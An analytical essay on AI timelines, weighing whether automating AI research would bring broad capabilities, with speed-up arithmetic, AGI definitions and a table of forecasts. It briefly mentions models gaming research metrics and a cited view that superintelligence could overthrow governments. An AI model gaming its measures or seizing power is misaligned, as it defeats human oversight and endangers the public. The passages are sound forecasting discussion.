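In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) uses mathematics as the main evidence that AI can become an excellent researcher. Patel reports that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in autumn 2026 took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies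 that this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a training recipe works, so testing thousands of candidate recipes would be much more valuable than testing random conjectures.

A company still has to decide what "works" means. Cindy Wu, a critic to whom Patel responds, argues that most of the work of building AGI is defining measures that a model can't game. Patel proposes several measures, including loss on held-out text and how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Loss is easy to check, but an automated researcher that pursued only lower loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Current models also seem weak at designing such measures, since METR's staff found none of the models' designs for AI evaluations useful.

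### How much faster could research go?

GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra came out a little over six years apart, so making the same progress in one year would require a pace about six times the average over that period. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and, as Patel reports, concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI use probably accounted for most of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI had substantially raised the pace, to between 1.3 and 2 times what it would otherwise have been, on the kind of task where narrow gains would show up.

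OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures are harder to interpret. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day in one summer. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says such spending is some evidence that researchers get a lot of value from the agents. But the increase could be partly an artefact, if OpenAI counted only its coding product and the researchers had previously used ChatGPT for the same work. Denain doesn't consider the companies' published figures strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration is imminent.

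The parts of a project that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. If those parts take up a share s of the time the project needs, and AI does everything else r times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/r) times as fast.

| Share that AI can't speed up | Overall speed if the rest is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
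| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If AI makes the work it helps with ten times faster, it would have to help with about 93% of the process to produce a sixfold speed-up. Long training runs and human decisions about which direction to take could easily take up more than the remaining 7%. Schulman similarly says that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times as productive. However, the share isn't fixed, because better AI might choose experiments so well that researchers need fewer of them. Progress in 2026 was also already faster than the six-year average, so Patel's forecast requires less than a sixfold increase over the current pace.

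### Do better methods help with everything?

The history of AI methods supports the idea that AI research can lead to broad capability gains. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them in many fields. These cases show that a method can be general even if the skills a model learns with it are not. A better way to run RL could help models learn both chemistry and contract work, but a developer might still have to supply tasks in each.

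Data could therefore delay the third step. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public pretraining datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Patel takes this as good news for automation, because the improvements came mainly from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other field. But filtering can't recover experiments nobody wrote down. The study also covers only pretraining, and models learned much of what they can do in office work and computer use later, from environments developers built for the purpose.

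The loop also has to keep going. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes AI that uses a fixed supply of computing power and real data more and more efficiently. If the first round of automated research doubles that efficiency, and each later round adds 70% as many doublings as the one before, the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 doublings, and efficiency levels off at about ten times its starting value. If every round added at least as many doublings as the last, growth would continue until it reached some physical limit. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to put a high probability on the loop running through many tenfold improvements.

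Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. He expects limits such as models' need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI automates research. That is possible, but it assumes that research can quickly supply the missing abilities, and people have not solved continual learning despite considerable effort. The four steps also depend on one another. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had, all four would have a 41% chance of holding.

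### How much breadth do definitions require?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition. Under it, an AI is general if its mental abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the leading psychological theory of human intelligence and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, so strength in one field can't dominate.

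| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Seven of the ten abilities improved, including hearing, which has little to do with mathematics or code, so by this measure the gains were fairly broad. But the forecast depends heavily on whether one extrapolates the total score or each ability separately. The total rose 30 points in 29 months, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029. At its own rate, working memory would not reach its maximum until late 2032, and the three abilities that did not improve would never reach theirs. Two models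 are too few for a reliable forecast, and Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still had no scores for newer models in August 2026.

The zero for storing memories is the biggest obstacle to simple extrapolation, because a better model doesn't automatically remember what happened last week. Developers compensate with very long prompts. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it makes a weakness look like a strength. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

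GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended partly on the help that OpenAI's software gave its memory. Without that help, using the test organisers' software, Astra scored only 62.7%, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes a definition that sets a lower standard of skill but a demanding test of breadth. Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. To qualify, it must pass a large set of tests on these tasks, and then teams with full access to the system must search for months without finding a weak point. Developers can train for the tests but can't know in advance where the teams will look, so if abilities are largely separate, the teams should fairly easily find one that wasn't trained. Legg's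 full AGI also includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, also defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, but the test he proposes measures something narrower. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes the test: developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The system couldn't have memorised the answer, so it would need originality to succeed. The test doesn't measure breadth, because a system could excel at theoretical physics but be unable to plan a dinner. Nearly every well-educated adult would fail it. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on.

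Some definitions of AGI require much less. Forrester, a consultancy, says that AGI has already arrived in a first, "competent" stage, which includes systems that work in a specific domain under close supervision. Almost entirely narrow gains could meet that definition. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may instead come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Each agent could then be a specialist, but someone would still have to train a specialist for each kind of work, and the group would need to handle problems that no single specialist covers.

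Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI that can do all AI research without people as a separate milestone from AGI, one that could come before or after it. Patel's argument holds only if this milestone comes first.

### What the forecasters assume

The forecasts below concern different milestones, and only some come with a clear assumption about breadth.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Assumption about breadth |
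|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 (provisional) | Remaining gaps will close soon; the cause is unclear |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Some technical limits remain; no stated view on transfer |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Models are narrow now, but better methods will be general |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Automated research will remove the remaining limits |
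| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | His main doubt concerns the feedback loop |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century | None shared by the whole panel |

Legg's earlier forecast for minimal AGI was 50% by 2028. The 65% figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg and Hassabis are two of the three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their launch essay, which concedes that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but adds that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". This expectation is consistent with either broad or narrow gains, because general improvement could close the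 gaps or the company could work through them one at a time.

Earlier in 2026, Hassabis estimated that AGI was three to five years away, and he now estimates two to three. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. His timetable therefore seems to depend on solving particular problems as well as on a rising trend, but neither Kanchwala nor 24matins reports how far he expects skills to transfer.

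Patel is the clearest about breadth. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or possibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind because progress in mathematics convinced him that well-scoped ability could be enough to automate AI research, which he expects to produce the breadth. He did not conclude that current models are already general.

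Erdil's reply shows that someone can expect fairly broad progress and still have long timelines. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any of the hugely varied video games on Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Yet his median date for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether automated research would accelerate itself, so evidence of better transfer between tasks might not bring their dates much closer together.

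If nobody slows AI development, the researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. This is Patel's summary of his view, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The summary includes no assumption about how broad the system's abilities would be, and they might not need to be broad, since great skill at hacking and AI research could make an AI dangerous before it could do most ordinary jobs.

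At the other extreme, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) said 2047. Both dates assume that AI reaches this milestone this century, so they leave out any chance panelists gave to it happening later or never. A single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the milestone, so narrow gains would push it back a long way. The institute polled the panel in April and May, months before GPT-6 Astra and the Millennium Prize result.

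Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the panel's forecasts and Legg's. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean between 2030 and 2033 if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027. A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those behind exceptional achievements, should outperform most professionals at mainly mental work. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster expect AI to reach that level at least 14 years later.
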